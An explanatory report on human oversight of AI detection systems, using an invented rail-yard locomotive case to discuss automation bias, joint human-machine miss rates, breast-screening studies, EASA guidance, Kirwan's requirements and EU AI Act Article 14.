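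Seeded errors are mistakes that the owner deliberately introduces so that people practise catching them. Airport security agencies insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags for this purpose. With one seeded miss a week, the yard operator would see a miss every week instead of once in 50 years. None of the trials with doctors tested this method. Dratsch's experiment suggests that errors alone are not enough, since its radiologists saw 12 wrong suggestions and often followed them, so the operator would also need to find out immediately about each missed test. However, a fake person inserted into live video could cover a real one or teach operators that a figure without an outline is probably a test.

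The system can also require a check before it carries out a command. This works only if people cannot complete the check without looking. People would soon press a button marked "I have checked the track" out of habit, much as drivers on the Swedish test track kept their hands on the wheel and still hit the obstacle. Jovchevski and colleagues propose two more demanding tools, which they expect to reduce automation bias. "Reflection machines" prompt people to reconsider the reasons for a decision, and "defeaters" present reasons to doubt the machine's output. Trials would need to measure how much these tools would reduce the bias and how much time they would take.

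### Two requirements for the yard

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to remain aware of automation bias, but testers need a more specific requirement.

In the error of omission, the operator does not brake because they take the detector's silence as a sign that the track is empty. A requirement has to separate this cause from a poor picture or a lack of time, which would also defeat an operator who had no detector. The comparison that Skitka's team used in 1999 does so:

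- When the detector misses a person who is visible on the video, operators who supervise the detector shall brake in time in at least 90 per cent of test scenes, and at most 5 percentage points less often than operators who watch the same scenes without a detector and do all the braking.

The 90 per cent limit is the credit that the analyst claimed for the operator, and the 5-point limit is the most bias allowed. If both groups brake in time in only 70 per cent of scenes, the designers should improve the picture or allow more time. If only the group with the detector does badly, they should change what the display shows, how many locomotives each operator has, or how operators practise. The requirement applies to these design choices, not to individual operators. Testing it takes many scenes. If both groups really brake in time in 90 per cent of scenes, the yard would need about 450 independent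 scenes per group for a four-in-five chance of demonstrating the 5-point limit with 95 per cent confidence. Operators have to do better than 90 per cent to pass the 90 per cent limit reliably, because a group whose true rate is exactly 90 per cent would score below it in about half of all tests.

For the error of commission, suppose the locomotive has stopped for a worker, who then kneels behind a buffer. The detector loses the worker, the outline disappears, and the operator restarts the locomotive. The locomotive is standing still, so there is time for the operator to judge first:

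- After the locomotive has stopped for a person, the display shall hide the detector's output until the operator has recorded whether anyone is on or near the track. If either the operator or the detector reports a person, the locomotive shall stay still until someone beside the track confirms by radio that it is empty.

Physicians in Chanda's study could abandon a correct answer after seeing the model's. Here the operator's report of a person stands even if the detector finds nobody, so a wrong output cannot lead the operator to withdraw it. The rule also covers under-reliance, because an operator who sees nobody cannot overrule a detector that has found someone. Operators may still get used to recording "nobody" without looking. Seeded errors are safer here than on a moving locomotive, because the display can show a stored picture containing a person while the brakes are on, then return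 to the live video.

Under this requirement, every false alarm delays work in the yard. If the detector mistakes a signal post for a person ten times in a shift and each radio confirmation takes two minutes, the yard loses 20 minutes, and the workers who answer the radio may start confirming without looking. The owner therefore has to set a limit on false stops along with this requirement, and the developers have to meet that limit without raising the detector's miss rate.

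## The chance that operator and machine fail together

The locomotive hits someone on the track only if the detector and the operator both miss them, leaving brake faults aside. The probability of this is:

P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(operator misses, given that the detector has missed).

The second factor is the conditional miss rate. The formula follows from counting. If the detector misses 100 people in 10,000 encounters and the operator fails to brake for 30 of those 100, both miss the same 30 people in 10,000 encounters, a rate of 1/100 × 30/100.

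This is true however much the operator relies on the detector. Analysts go wrong when they replace the conditional miss rate with one that is easier to measure, such as the share of people the operator misses when driving without a detector. That rate gives the right answer only if the two misses are independent, meaning the operator is no more likely to miss someone the detector has missed than to miss anyone else.

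### The yard in numbers

Suppose that a person is on the track ahead 0.01 times an hour, and that the owner and the regulator tolerate one strike in a million hours. The earlier limit of one failed stop in 5,000 allowed for people who jump clear. If every joint miss counts as a strike, the limit is stricter:

1/1,000,000 ÷ 1/100 = 1/10,000.

The three illustrative cases in the table all assume that the display outlines each person the detector has found, which gives the operator about eight seconds to notice a missing outline and brake.

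| | Independent misses | Dependent misses | Dependent misses, better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's miss rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00033 (1 in 3,000) |
| Conditional miss rate | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both miss | 1 in 10,000 | 30 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Strikes | One in a million hours | One in 33,000 hours | One in a million hours |

In the first case, the yard just meets its limit. In the second, it exceeds the limit by a factor of 30, even though the detector is the same and so is the operator's performance when driving alone. To meet the limit, the developers have to cut the detector's miss rate to about 1 in 3,000.

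Without an operator, the detector would need a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. The operator therefore relaxes the requirement on the detector about threefold, whereas an analyst who assumed independence would have calculated a hundredfold. Even the threefold benefit would shrink if the operator checked the detector less because it had improved. If the operator's conditional miss rate rose to 0.6, the detector would need a miss rate of 1 in 6,000.

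### Why the misses coincide

An operator and a machine can fail together for two reasons. People check a machine less when it usually works (see the section on automation bias), and some scenes are hard for both people and machines. For example, low sun can hide a worker from both the detector and an operator who watches the same cameras.

A second set of invented figures shows how the two reasons combine. In this example, two per cent of encounters happen in low sun, and the rule that the locomotive stops before a stretch of track it cannot read is not yet in place.

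| | Low sun | Other conditions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Operator misses when driving without a detector | 30% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Supervising operator misses someone the detector has missed | 35% | 10% | 30% |

Four-fifths of the detector's misses happen in low sun. An operator who stayed as alert as when driving alone would therefore still miss about 24 per cent of the people the detector misses, compared with 1 per cent of people overall. Reduced checking raises the 24 per cent to 30 per cent.

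Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, express the effect of hard cases as an extra term. If the operator's chance of missing someone depends on the scene but not on what the detector does, then:

P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(operator misses) + covariance.

The covariance measures how much the scenes that are hard for the detector also tend to be hard for the operator. Here the product of the two averages is 1 in 10,000, and the covariance adds another 23 in 10,000. The covariance is negative when scenes that are hard for one tend to be easier for the other, and the pair then fails together less often than two independent observers would.

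Redundant machines raise the same problem. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) explains that engineers can multiply the failure rates of two neural networks only if their errors are independent, and must otherwise include the covariance. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example with two steps of an AI security agent, each of which fails 5 per cent of the time. If the failures were independent, both steps would fail in 0.25 per cent of runs. With the correlation the researchers measured, both fail in 1.67 per cent, 6.7 times as often. The same correlation lowers the chance that at least one step fails from 9.75 to 8.3 per cent. Correlation therefore helps in a system that any single failure would defeat, but it hurts in the yard, where the second observer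 is there to catch what the first one misses.

A person and a neural network should share fewer weaknesses than two similar networks do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues this about human review of AI-written software, though it accepts that teams of people also make the same mistakes on inputs that are hard for everyone. It concludes that someone has to measure whether a particular person is independent of a particular machine, and that a badly organised review easily destroys that independence, as the shared cameras do in the yard.

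Under US aviation guidance, the FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe. By that standard, the yard's owner could not present the detector and the operator as separate protections when the sun is low.

### Evidence from breast screening

Breast screening provides some of the clearest measurements of both effects. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a study of an early computer aid that marked suspicious areas on X-ray films. Twenty film readers used it to judge 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the aid missed 20 of the cancers, marking either nothing or only the wrong places. The readers did so badly that the researchers gave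 the same films to 19 others, who worked without the aid.

| Cancers | Missed by readers without the aid | Missed by readers with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 that the aid marked correctly | 10% | 19% |
| 11 that the aid marked in the wrong place | 34% | 47% |
| 9 that the aid left unmarked | 54% | 79% |

Readers without the aid missed about 43 per cent of the cancers that the aid had missed, and 10 per cent of those it had marked correctly. They never saw its output, so the difference must come from the films. Readers with the aid missed about 61 per cent of the cancers it had missed. The extra 18 percentage points suggest that the lack of a mark misled them, although they had been told to examine the films in the normal way.

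The aid may not account for all 18 points, because the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The group with the aid also missed more of the correctly marked cancers, though that difference may be due to chance. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without those six, readers caught 33 per cent of the unmarked cancers with the aid and 54 per cent without it. The yard should not use these percentages, because the aid is more than 20 years old and its misses were far more common in the test than in a clinic. But they show that a conditional miss rate of 0.3 is not pessimistic for a hard visual task.

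### Which improvement helps most

In the yard, if supervising operators were as alert as operators driving alone, joint misses would fall only from 30 to 24 in 10,000. If the locomotive instead stopped before every stretch in low sun, joint misses would fall to about 2 in 10,000, which is still twice the limit.

Strigini and colleagues found a similar pattern in a worked example of breast screening, using invented but realistic figures. One case in ten was difficult, and readers using the aid missed 18.9 per cent of cancers. Cutting the aid's misses tenfold on the easy cases reduced this only to 18.7 per cent, because readers did almost as well on those cases when the aid failed. Making the same improvement on the difficult cases instead reduced it to 17.1 per cent.

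The reader makes the final decision in screening, so a reader can still dismiss a cancer that a perfect aid has marked. This limit does not apply in the yard as long as either the detector or the operator can stop the locomotive and the operator cannot release the brake too early.

A detector with a higher average miss rate could make the yard safer. Suppose a heat-sensing camera misses 2 per cent of people, twice as many as the ordinary one, but works equally well in all light. If the operator behaves as before, joint misses fall from 30 to 21 in 10,000, because most of the new detector's misses happen where the operator can see. A requirement that limited only the average miss rate would rule out this camera.

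The conditional miss rate also depends on the mix of scenes. In the breast-screening example, the figures imply that the same readers, with the same aid, would miss 61 per cent of the aid's misses in a trial where one case in five was difficult, but 46 per cent in a clinic where one in ten was. The yard's owner should therefore measure the rate separately for low sun, darkness, rain and clear light, and weight the results by how often each condition occurs.

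### False alarms

A lower detection threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. Because people are so rarely on the track, even a modest number of false alarms swamps the real ones. With one false alarm an hour and 0.01 real ones:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 1) ≈ 1/100.

About one alarm in 100 is real. For half of all alarms to be real, false alarms would have to be as rare as people on the track, occurring about once every 100 hours.

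The better the detector separates people from other things, the less this conflicts with the limit on misses. For a rough estimate from a simple model, suppose the locomotive passes 60 objects an hour that resemble a person, and that the detector's scores for people and for these objects form two bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | People missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
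| Starting point | 1 in 100 | 1 an hour | 1 in 100 |
| Lowered to meet the miss limit | 1 in 3,000 | 9 an hour | 1 in 900 |
| Raised to make false alarms rare | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100 hours | Nearly half |

No threshold meets both limits. At nine false alarms an hour, with two minutes of radio confirmation for each, the locomotive would stand still for 18 minutes of every hour. To meet both limits, the developers would have to increase the distance between the centres of the two curves from about 4.5 standard deviations to 7. Tuning cannot do this, so they would need a better model or another sensor. Real scores seldom follow bell curves closely, especially at the extremes, so the exact numbers would differ.

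False alarms can also increase the conditional miss rate by leading people to rely on the absence of an alarm. The aid in the breast-screening study placed about two marks on an average case, although most cases are healthy. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers therefore found the absence of marks more informative than the marks, and treated an unmarked film as probably normal. A yard operator whose detector stops for every signal post could likewise conclude that the track must be empty if the detector hasn't stopped.

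### Whether human error can have a number

Engineers disagree about whether anyone can reliably estimate the operator's part of the formula. Human reliability analysis, which developed mainly in the nuclear industry, is an attempt to do so. An analyst lists the actions people must take after a fault and assigns each a basic probability of error, from data or expert judgement, then adjusts these probabilities for conditions that affect performance, such as stress, time pressure, training and the quality of the displays. The results go into a fault tree alongside the failure rates of pumps and valves.

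The method's best-known version, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), has five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. If *N* is the probability of an error taken by itself and *w* is the weight for the chosen level, the probability of the error after an earlier failure is:

*w* + (1 − *w*) × *N*.

THERP's equations describe successive human actions, not a person and a machine, but applying them to the yard shows how much the result depends on the level chosen. The table uses *N* = 0.01.

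| Dependence | *w* | Conditional miss rate | Detector miss rate the yard would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| Low | 1/20 | 6% | 1 in 600 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 15% | 1 in 1,500 |
| High | 1/2 | 51% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |

An analyst who rates dependence as "low" instead of "high" makes the requirement on the detector about eight times less strict. THERP's weights for these levels have no documented technical basis. The THERP handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

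The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has developed a replacement that drops THERP's five levels. The analyst instead works out how failing at one action changes the circumstances of the next, and which causes of error the first failure makes more likely. For example, a crew that misreads a situation may carry the same mistaken belief into its next decision. The NRC took public comments on the guidance, *Research Information Letter Report* (2025), until 26 January 2026. A companion method separates the chance of running out of time from the chance of responding wrongly. This would suit the yard, because a longer warning addresses the first problem and a clearer display addresses the second.

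In the Journal of System Safety's *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (2023), Birch, Miller and Bradley criticize existing methods as complicated, costly, often specific to nuclear plants and hard to compare. They propose a simpler method for work such as driving and remote operation that combines fault trees, event trees and adjusted error probabilities. It is easier to apply, but its results still depend on those probabilities.

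Aviation regulators are more sceptical that the probability of human error can be estimated. The guidance on crew error in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* warns that no validated method can reliably predict how probable such errors are, or all the sequences of events they may be part of. Applicants are to look for possible errors and show that the crew can detect them, recover from them or survive their effects. A handbook on human error in space systems from the European standards body CEN (2021) also leaves out probabilistic analysis of human behaviour.

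The sceptics have a strong case against general tables of human error probabilities. A probability for "operator fails to respond to alarm" from a power station is a poor guide to the performance of a person watching video of a rail yard. However, assessors who leave out the number still assume one implicitly. The FAA puts no figure on crew error, but it allows applicants to take credit for crew action in quantitative assessments. An applicant who takes full credit in effect assumes a conditional miss rate of zero.

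The yard's owner also needs only the rate at which trained operators miss one kind of danger on one display, not a general prediction of human error, and can measure that rate in a simulator. EASA allow an applicant to use a quantitative approach after establishing that it is valid. But they consider it infeasible to set criteria for how often errors occur in simulator evaluations, so they would probably not accept the yard's 90 per cent limit for a cockpit.

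An analyst can respect both positions by using the formula in reverse, starting from the target to work out how reliable the operator must be. If the detector misses one person in 1,000, the yard meets its target only if the operator misses at most one in ten of the people the detector missed. This is a requirement on the design, not a prediction about the operator. Without evidence that operators do that well, the analyst should give the operator less credit and require more from the machine. A later section covers how many trials such evidence takes.

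### Whether people and machines do better together

Early results in breast screening were encouraging. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* reports that researchers concluded one reader with a computer aid was an alternative to two readers, although more women were recalled for further tests. CancerNetwork's *AI and Radiologists Together* describes a later study in which a hybrid of a neural network and expert radiologists outperformed either alone.

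A broader and less encouraging review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks. Combinations tended to gain when the person alone was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. The experiments used systems that are now several generations old, and as systems get stronger, people will more often work with one that outperforms them.

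Chanda's more recent experiment fits this pattern. Seeing a language model's answers raised physicians' accuracy by about 12 percentage points, to 82.6 per cent. The published counts imply that the model was wrong on two of the 16 questions, so it would have scored 87.5 per cent alone, more than the physicians scored with its help.

Those counts also show the two reasons for joint failure. Before the physicians saw the model's answers, they were wrong 27 per cent of the time when the model was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. They then gave up 17 correct answers, which raised the second figure to about 66 per cent, assuming that nobody who had shared the model's error corrected it. These percentages are rough because they come from only two questions, but they show that a team's average accuracy can rise by 12 points while the person becomes worse at catching the machine's errors.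 The improved average is therefore the wrong figure to cite as evidence for the operator in a safety case.

In the yard, either the detector or the operator can brake the locomotive without the other's agreement, so the finding that combinations do worse than the better partner does not apply directly. Adding an operator therefore cannot increase the number of missed people, as long as the operator cannot release the brake while the detector still detects someone. It can increase the number of needless stops, because the operator's false alarms add to the detector's.

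## Writing human factors as requirements that can be checked

An analyst who gives the operator credit for reducing risk has to write down what the operator will do. The easiest requirement to write is "The operator shall remain attentive." In the yard, a person is on the track ahead once in 100 operating hours, so an operator who works eight-hour shifts would have to stay attentive for about 12 shifts between encounters. This requirement, like the rule that the operator must watch the video at all times, changes nothing in the machine.

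Requiring the operator to be attentive leaves the risk to the track worker unchanged but moves responsibility for it from the designers to the operator. If the operator misses a worker, the operator was by definition not attentive. Investigators can then conclude that the machine met its requirements and the operator did not, so no accident could show that the requirement itself was wrong.

A requirement that engineers can check passes four tests:

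- Its owner can meet it. Operators cannot choose how many locomotives they supervise, but the yard's owner can.
- It has a measurable criterion. Two testers could disagree about whether someone was attentive, but not about whether they pressed the brake within eight seconds.
- It states the conditions, such as the light, the number of locomotives and how long the operator has been on shift.
- It traces back to a hazard. An engineer can say which unsafe action it makes less likely, and why.

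A requirement can have an owner, a criterion and conditions and still do little for safety. One example is "The yard's owner shall test every operator's eyesight once a year", for which an optician could supply the criterion and the conditions. Poor eyesight is not the main reason operators miss people the detector has missed, so the test would leave most of the hazard in place.

### Machine, interface, operation and assumption

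The bad example contains several demands. An analyst can separate them by asking who or what would have to change for the operator to notice a worker in time. The table rewrites the example in four ways, using invented figures.

| Applies to | Rewritten version | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | While the locomotive is moving, the system shall sound a warning if the operator has not looked at the track picture for 2 seconds, and shall brake after 4 seconds. | The locomotive's developers |
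| The interface | The display shall highlight any object on or near the track that the detector cannot identify, at least 45 metres ahead, and shall do so at most six times an hour. | The display's designers |
| The operation | The yard shall give each operator only one moving locomotive, no other task while it moves, and a break after at most 40 minutes. | The yard's owner |
| A recorded assumption | Under these conditions, operators brake in time for at least 90 per cent of the visible people the detector misses. | The analyst, who has to provide the evidence |

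The time limits for the machine come from the earlier time budget. Suppose the operator looks away just as an undetected worker comes within 45 metres. If the operator never looks back, the locomotive starts braking 34 metres from the worker and stops 12 metres away. If the operator looks back a second after the warning, about five seconds remain. Deciding and acting take three seconds, so the operator has about two seconds to notice that the worker has no outline.

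The two-second limit is so strict that an operator who also keeps a radio log would set off the warning all day. The machine requirement is therefore practical only if the yard's owner removes the operator's other tasks. The interface requirement covers the case where someone looks straight at the picture without seeing the danger. It would have applied to the Uber car in Tempe, but it does not protect a worker whom the detector has missed.

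The 40 minutes in the operational requirement is a placeholder. To find the right limit, the owner has to measure when operators' miss rate starts to rise. Training also belongs in the operational requirement, because the owner decides how often operators practise catching a missed worker.

Unlike the other three, the recorded assumption does not oblige anyone to do anything. If it is false, the analyst's calculation is wrong, as with Boeing's untested assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS. An analyst should therefore record the evidence for each assumption, the conditions in which the evidence holds, and what will change if the assumption proves false. In the yard, if operators brake in time for only 70 per cent of the people the detector misses, the owner could limit the locomotive to 5 km/h, which would give an operator 28 seconds instead of eight to react to an undetected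 worker 45 metres ahead.

If a manager instead disciplines operators for falling below 90 per cent, the assumption becomes "the operator shall remain attentive" again. The instruction to watch the track can stay in the operator's handbook, but it does not count as risk reduction by itself.

### EASA's objectives for AI in aviation

European aviation already places this duty on the designer. Under CS 25.1302, which covers the cockpits of large aeroplanes, "installed equipment must enable the flight crew to manage errors" of the kinds that can reasonably be expected in service. The rule explicitly assumes the crew are "acting in good faith", excludes errors of skill in flying the aircraft by hand, and sets no numerical limit. EASA considers it a valid starting point for AI that assists a person, and its 2024 concept paper (Issue 2) adds objectives for AI that shares a task with a person. The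 EU has no comparable human factors rule for the design of air traffic management equipment.

Most of the objectives pass the first test because they begin with "The applicant should", and the applicant is the company seeking approval, which controls the design. EASA suggests ways to meet many of the objectives. They are not binding, but EASA can refer to them in individual certification projects. The table assesses seven of them.

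| Objective | What the applicant should do | What a tester would still need |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-12 | Define explanations that let users assess whether a decision is appropriate | How often users have to judge correctly |
| EXP-19 | Tell users about unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act | A time limit |
| HF-03 | Enable user and system to share situational awareness | A comparison with the true situation |
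| HF-07 | Detect poor decisions by the user when time is short, and give an alert | A definition of a poor decision and a limit on wrong alerts |
| HF-21 | Let the system switch from spoken language to other means of communication | Nothing, because the tester can switch speech off and see |
| HF-26 | Minimise the likelihood of user errors caused by the design | A level at which the likelihood is low enough |
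| HF-29 | Provide opportunities to detect users' errors | The share of errors that must be detected |

HF-21 is the easiest to check because it describes a function that is either present or missing, but it also has the weakest connection to an accident. The objectives that matter most for safety describe results, such as good judgement or shared awareness, and EASA leaves the thresholds to the applicant. This is reasonable because the document covers everything from a radio-frequency assistant to a virtual co-pilot, and no single number would suit both. But an objective copied into a specification becomes a requirement only when the applicant adds a number.

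#### Explanations

EASA's guidance on explanations is the most developed. It covers what an explanation should contain, how detailed it should be and when it should appear. For example, a system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew before it does so, because the action affects how the aircraft performs. When time is critical, EASA accepts an explanation afterwards. It also counts what users learn in training as "latent explainability", which they can use when they have no time to read. The idea suits the yard, where an operator with a second to react can use only what they already know about the detector's weaknesses.

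EXP-13 could increase automation bias. It says the level of detail may depend on "the general trust given to the system", because users who trust the system may accept less detail. In the yard, the operators with the most trust would then receive the least information, although they are the most likely to assume that no alert from the detector means the area is clear. A safer requirement would tie the level of detail to how reliable the detector is in the current conditions. EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that explanations are valid, but EASA suggests no method for showing this.

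#### Teaming

For HF-03, EASA says that the shared awareness should reflect the user's, and that the system should be able to modify its picture of the situation at the user's request. Elsewhere it asks for trials to show that the system's picture represents the user's awareness. These trials would reveal a mismatch, such as a locomotive that is in coupling mode when the operator thinks it is not. But if the detector classifies the track as empty and the operator also thinks it is, their pictures match even while the locomotive rolls towards a worker, so the test has to compare each picture with what is actually on the track.

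HF-07 would have the machine supervise the person. EASA acknowledges that whether a decision is poor depends on the context and the information available, and suggests looking for signs such as stress in the user's voice. But a pilot who sounds stressed may still be making the right decision. If the machine wrongly objects, the pilot may abandon that decision, as some of Chanda's physicians did. Such a requirement therefore needs a limit on false objections as well as on missed errors.

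#### Workload

EASA lists workload management as a theme of its human factors guidance, but the 2024 paper has no section on it. The paper discusses workload mainly in its advice on communication. For example, the system might speak when the user's hands are busy and use the screen when the user is talking. This advice affects how information reaches a busy person but does not limit their workload.

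Workload can instead be a condition in a performance requirement. For the yard, the requirement might read, "When operators answer a radio call every three minutes, their rate of braking in time shall be no more than 5 percentage points lower than when they answer no calls." If operators don't meet this requirement, the owner knows that somebody else has to answer the radio.

#### Errors

EASA expects errors of commission to become more likely as AI systems take on more authority, and describes users who forget to check because they believe the AI "has it covered". The objectives that follow mostly address a different kind of error. The suggested measures include checking an entry's format, reading it back to the user and offering a correction. These catch a pilot who types the wrong radio frequency, but not an operator who fails to brake, because that operator has entered nothing for the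 system to check.

One suggestion does cover omissions by having the system point out when the user has not taken an expected action, such as changing the radio frequency on entering a new area. But a detector that has missed a worker has no basis for prompting anyone to brake. EASA's guidance on abnormal situations has the same difficulty, since it calls for the AI system to determine whether it is working but giving inappropriate output. A detector could identify its own misses only with the help of a separate sensor, which the requirement would have to cover.

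### From guidance to rules

EASA took the first step towards binding rules on 10 November 2025 by publishing Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to EASA, the notice contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the notice covers Levels 1 and 2, includes guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and was open for public comment for three months.

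The proposal also moves over-reliance from EASA's ethics objectives to human factors, according to the agency's slides from November 2025. This is sensible because an applicant can address an ethical concern with a written assessment, whereas a human factors specialist would normally expect evidence from users. The move will make a practical difference only if applicants also have to say how much over-reliance is acceptable.

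EASA told the trade publisher Halldale (*Navigating the Runway*) that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system can be and does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. This ban also helps with human factors, because if a detector changed every week, an operator's knowledge of its weaknesses would go out of date, and so would any test of how well operators catch its misses.

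In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that people must remain "the sole decision-making authority" and warns against giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. This would settle who decides without making the decision easier to get right. An operator with authority but too little information is in much the same position as one told to remain attentive.

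A second proposal is to connect these general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the programme as still moving towards aviation-specific regulations. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 or Level 3A system to gain approval before 2035. If that is right, there is still time to find suitable thresholds, although AI developers may want approval sooner.

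The proposed Issue 3 of EASA's concept paper (2026) extends the guidance to Level 3. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Issue 3, describes two forms of oversight for this level. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system alerts them, and in delegated oversight, an independent system takes over the monitoring.

Delegated oversight replaces a demand on a person's attention with a requirement on a machine, which engineers can test over thousands of hours. Its value depends on how independent the second system is from the detector, so the requirement for the yard should limit how often both miss the same person.

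### Kirwan's 165 requirements

Regulators mostly address manufacturers, so their objectives cover staffing and working conditions in less detail. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, which Barry Kirwan of the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL published in April 2025, also covers these topics. It contains 165 requirements in eight areas, and shares 51 of those requirements with EASA's guidance. Kirwan wrote the requirements as questions. A design team answers each one with "yes", "no", "not applicable" or "to be decided", and justifies the answer.

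| Area | Requirements | Sample question or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Do users take part in identifying hazards? |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | If the AI unexpectedly gives up control, does the person have enough information to take over safely? |
| Sense-making | 44 | Can the person see which data the AI ignored? |
| Communication | 21 | Do users know the limits of the AI's language abilities? |
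| Teamworking | 11 | Are there enough skilled people to recover the situation if the AI fails? |
| Errors and failure management | 13 | Can the person check the true state of the system on displays that do not depend on the AI? |
| Competencies and training | 18 | New skills and new training needs |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | Staffing, user acceptance, ethics and wellbeing |

(The counts add up to 167, two more than Kirwan's stated total.)

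The question about independent displays would be especially useful in the yard. In low sun the answer is "no", because the raw video the operator sees comes from the detector's own cameras. A design team might still answer "yes", because the operator can see that video as well as the detector's outlines. The question works only if the team asks it separately for each condition.

Kirwan tested the set on three prototypes in HAIKU, an EU research project. One was a cockpit assistant for a pilot flying alone. When a sudden event startles the pilot, the assistant highlights the most important instruments and can call out a prompt such as "vertical speed!". Five pilots tried the first version in an A320 simulator, and 12 took part in a second round.

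The review of the cockpit assistant raised 27 issues for the designers to consider. They included whether the pilot could tell if the assistant was on, how the pilot would keep an overview during the emergency, and whether the assistant might interfere with other alerts. Boeing's assessment of MCAS left out an issue similar to the last one. The review also led the team to plan workload measurements and a systematic search for ways the assistant could fail.

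This is good evidence that the questions help designers find gaps, but weaker evidence that they make flying safer. No comparable team designed an assistant without the questions, and the review did not measure whether pilots performed better after the changes. Kirwan has since worked on a broader assessment framework. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) presents it as a way to cover trustworthiness and ethics as well as safety.

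### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must let them understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

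The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the yard, the developer would provide the outlines and the stop button, while the yard's owner would choose the operators, train them and decide how many locomotives each one watches.

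The duty to provide a means of stopping the system is easy to test. The duty concerning automation bias is assigned to a responsible party, but it has no measurable criterion and is about awareness, not behaviour. The trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness may not be enough. A provider could argue that a clear warning in the manual meets the duty. The yard's safety case needs a figure for how often the people overseeing the system catch its errors, but Article 14 does not expressly require either the provider or the deployer to measure this.

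Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, cars or trains. EU lawmakers instead have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write the rules for each of these industries. EASA explains that Article 108 of the Act adds this obligation to the EU's basic aviation regulation. The resulting aviation rules could contain the measurable criteria that Article 14 lacks.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Under the original text, the high-risk requirements would apply to listed uses, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

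### Making the car check the driver

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is still engaged, using signs such as hands on the wheel and gaze direction. If the driver seems disengaged, the car must give a warning and then escalate it. If the driver still does not respond, the car must stop.

The driver remains responsible for supervising, but the manufacturer must now build a function that an inspector can test. The criterion for such a function can be precise. For example, a separate EU rule on distraction warnings requires new cars travelling at 50 km/h or more to warn a driver who has been looking down for 3.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 49 metres in that time.

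Whether driver monitoring prevents accidents depends on why the driver fails to act. In the Tempe crash, a monitor could have warned the safety driver or stopped the car. On the Swedish test track, almost all the drivers were watching the road just before they reached the obstacle, so a gaze monitor would have warned almost none of them at that point. A monitor that judged attention over the whole drive might have helped more, since most of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road earlier.

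A monitoring function can also be too weak. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen their checks on drivers, after the road safety regulator NHTSA found that the existing controls might not prevent misuse. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, partly because cars with the update had crashed.

The gaze limit proposed for the yard has the same strengths and weaknesses. It can support the assumption that operators are looking at the track, but the assumption that they will brake in time needs evidence from scenes where the detector missed someone.

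### Whether checklists reward paperwork

Critics of long requirement lists worry that teams will focus on producing acceptable answers and lose sight of how people actually work with the machine. EASA itself warns that the themes of its framework are most useful together "rather than as separate checklists". The HAIKU teams' published answers show that the critics' worry is justified.

One item covers whether people trust the AI without trusting it too much, and whether they have learned to recognise when it malfunctions. The teams answered "yes", explaining that pilots and controllers did not over-trust the assistants because they knew these were prototypes. But the teams also wrote that nobody had taught them to recognise faulty behaviour, so the answer to the second half should have been "no". The first half may stop being true once the assistants are finished products. Another item covers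 whether the AI can explain itself to some extent. The cockpit team's "yes" recorded only that the feature existed, as its pilots had little time to use the explanations.

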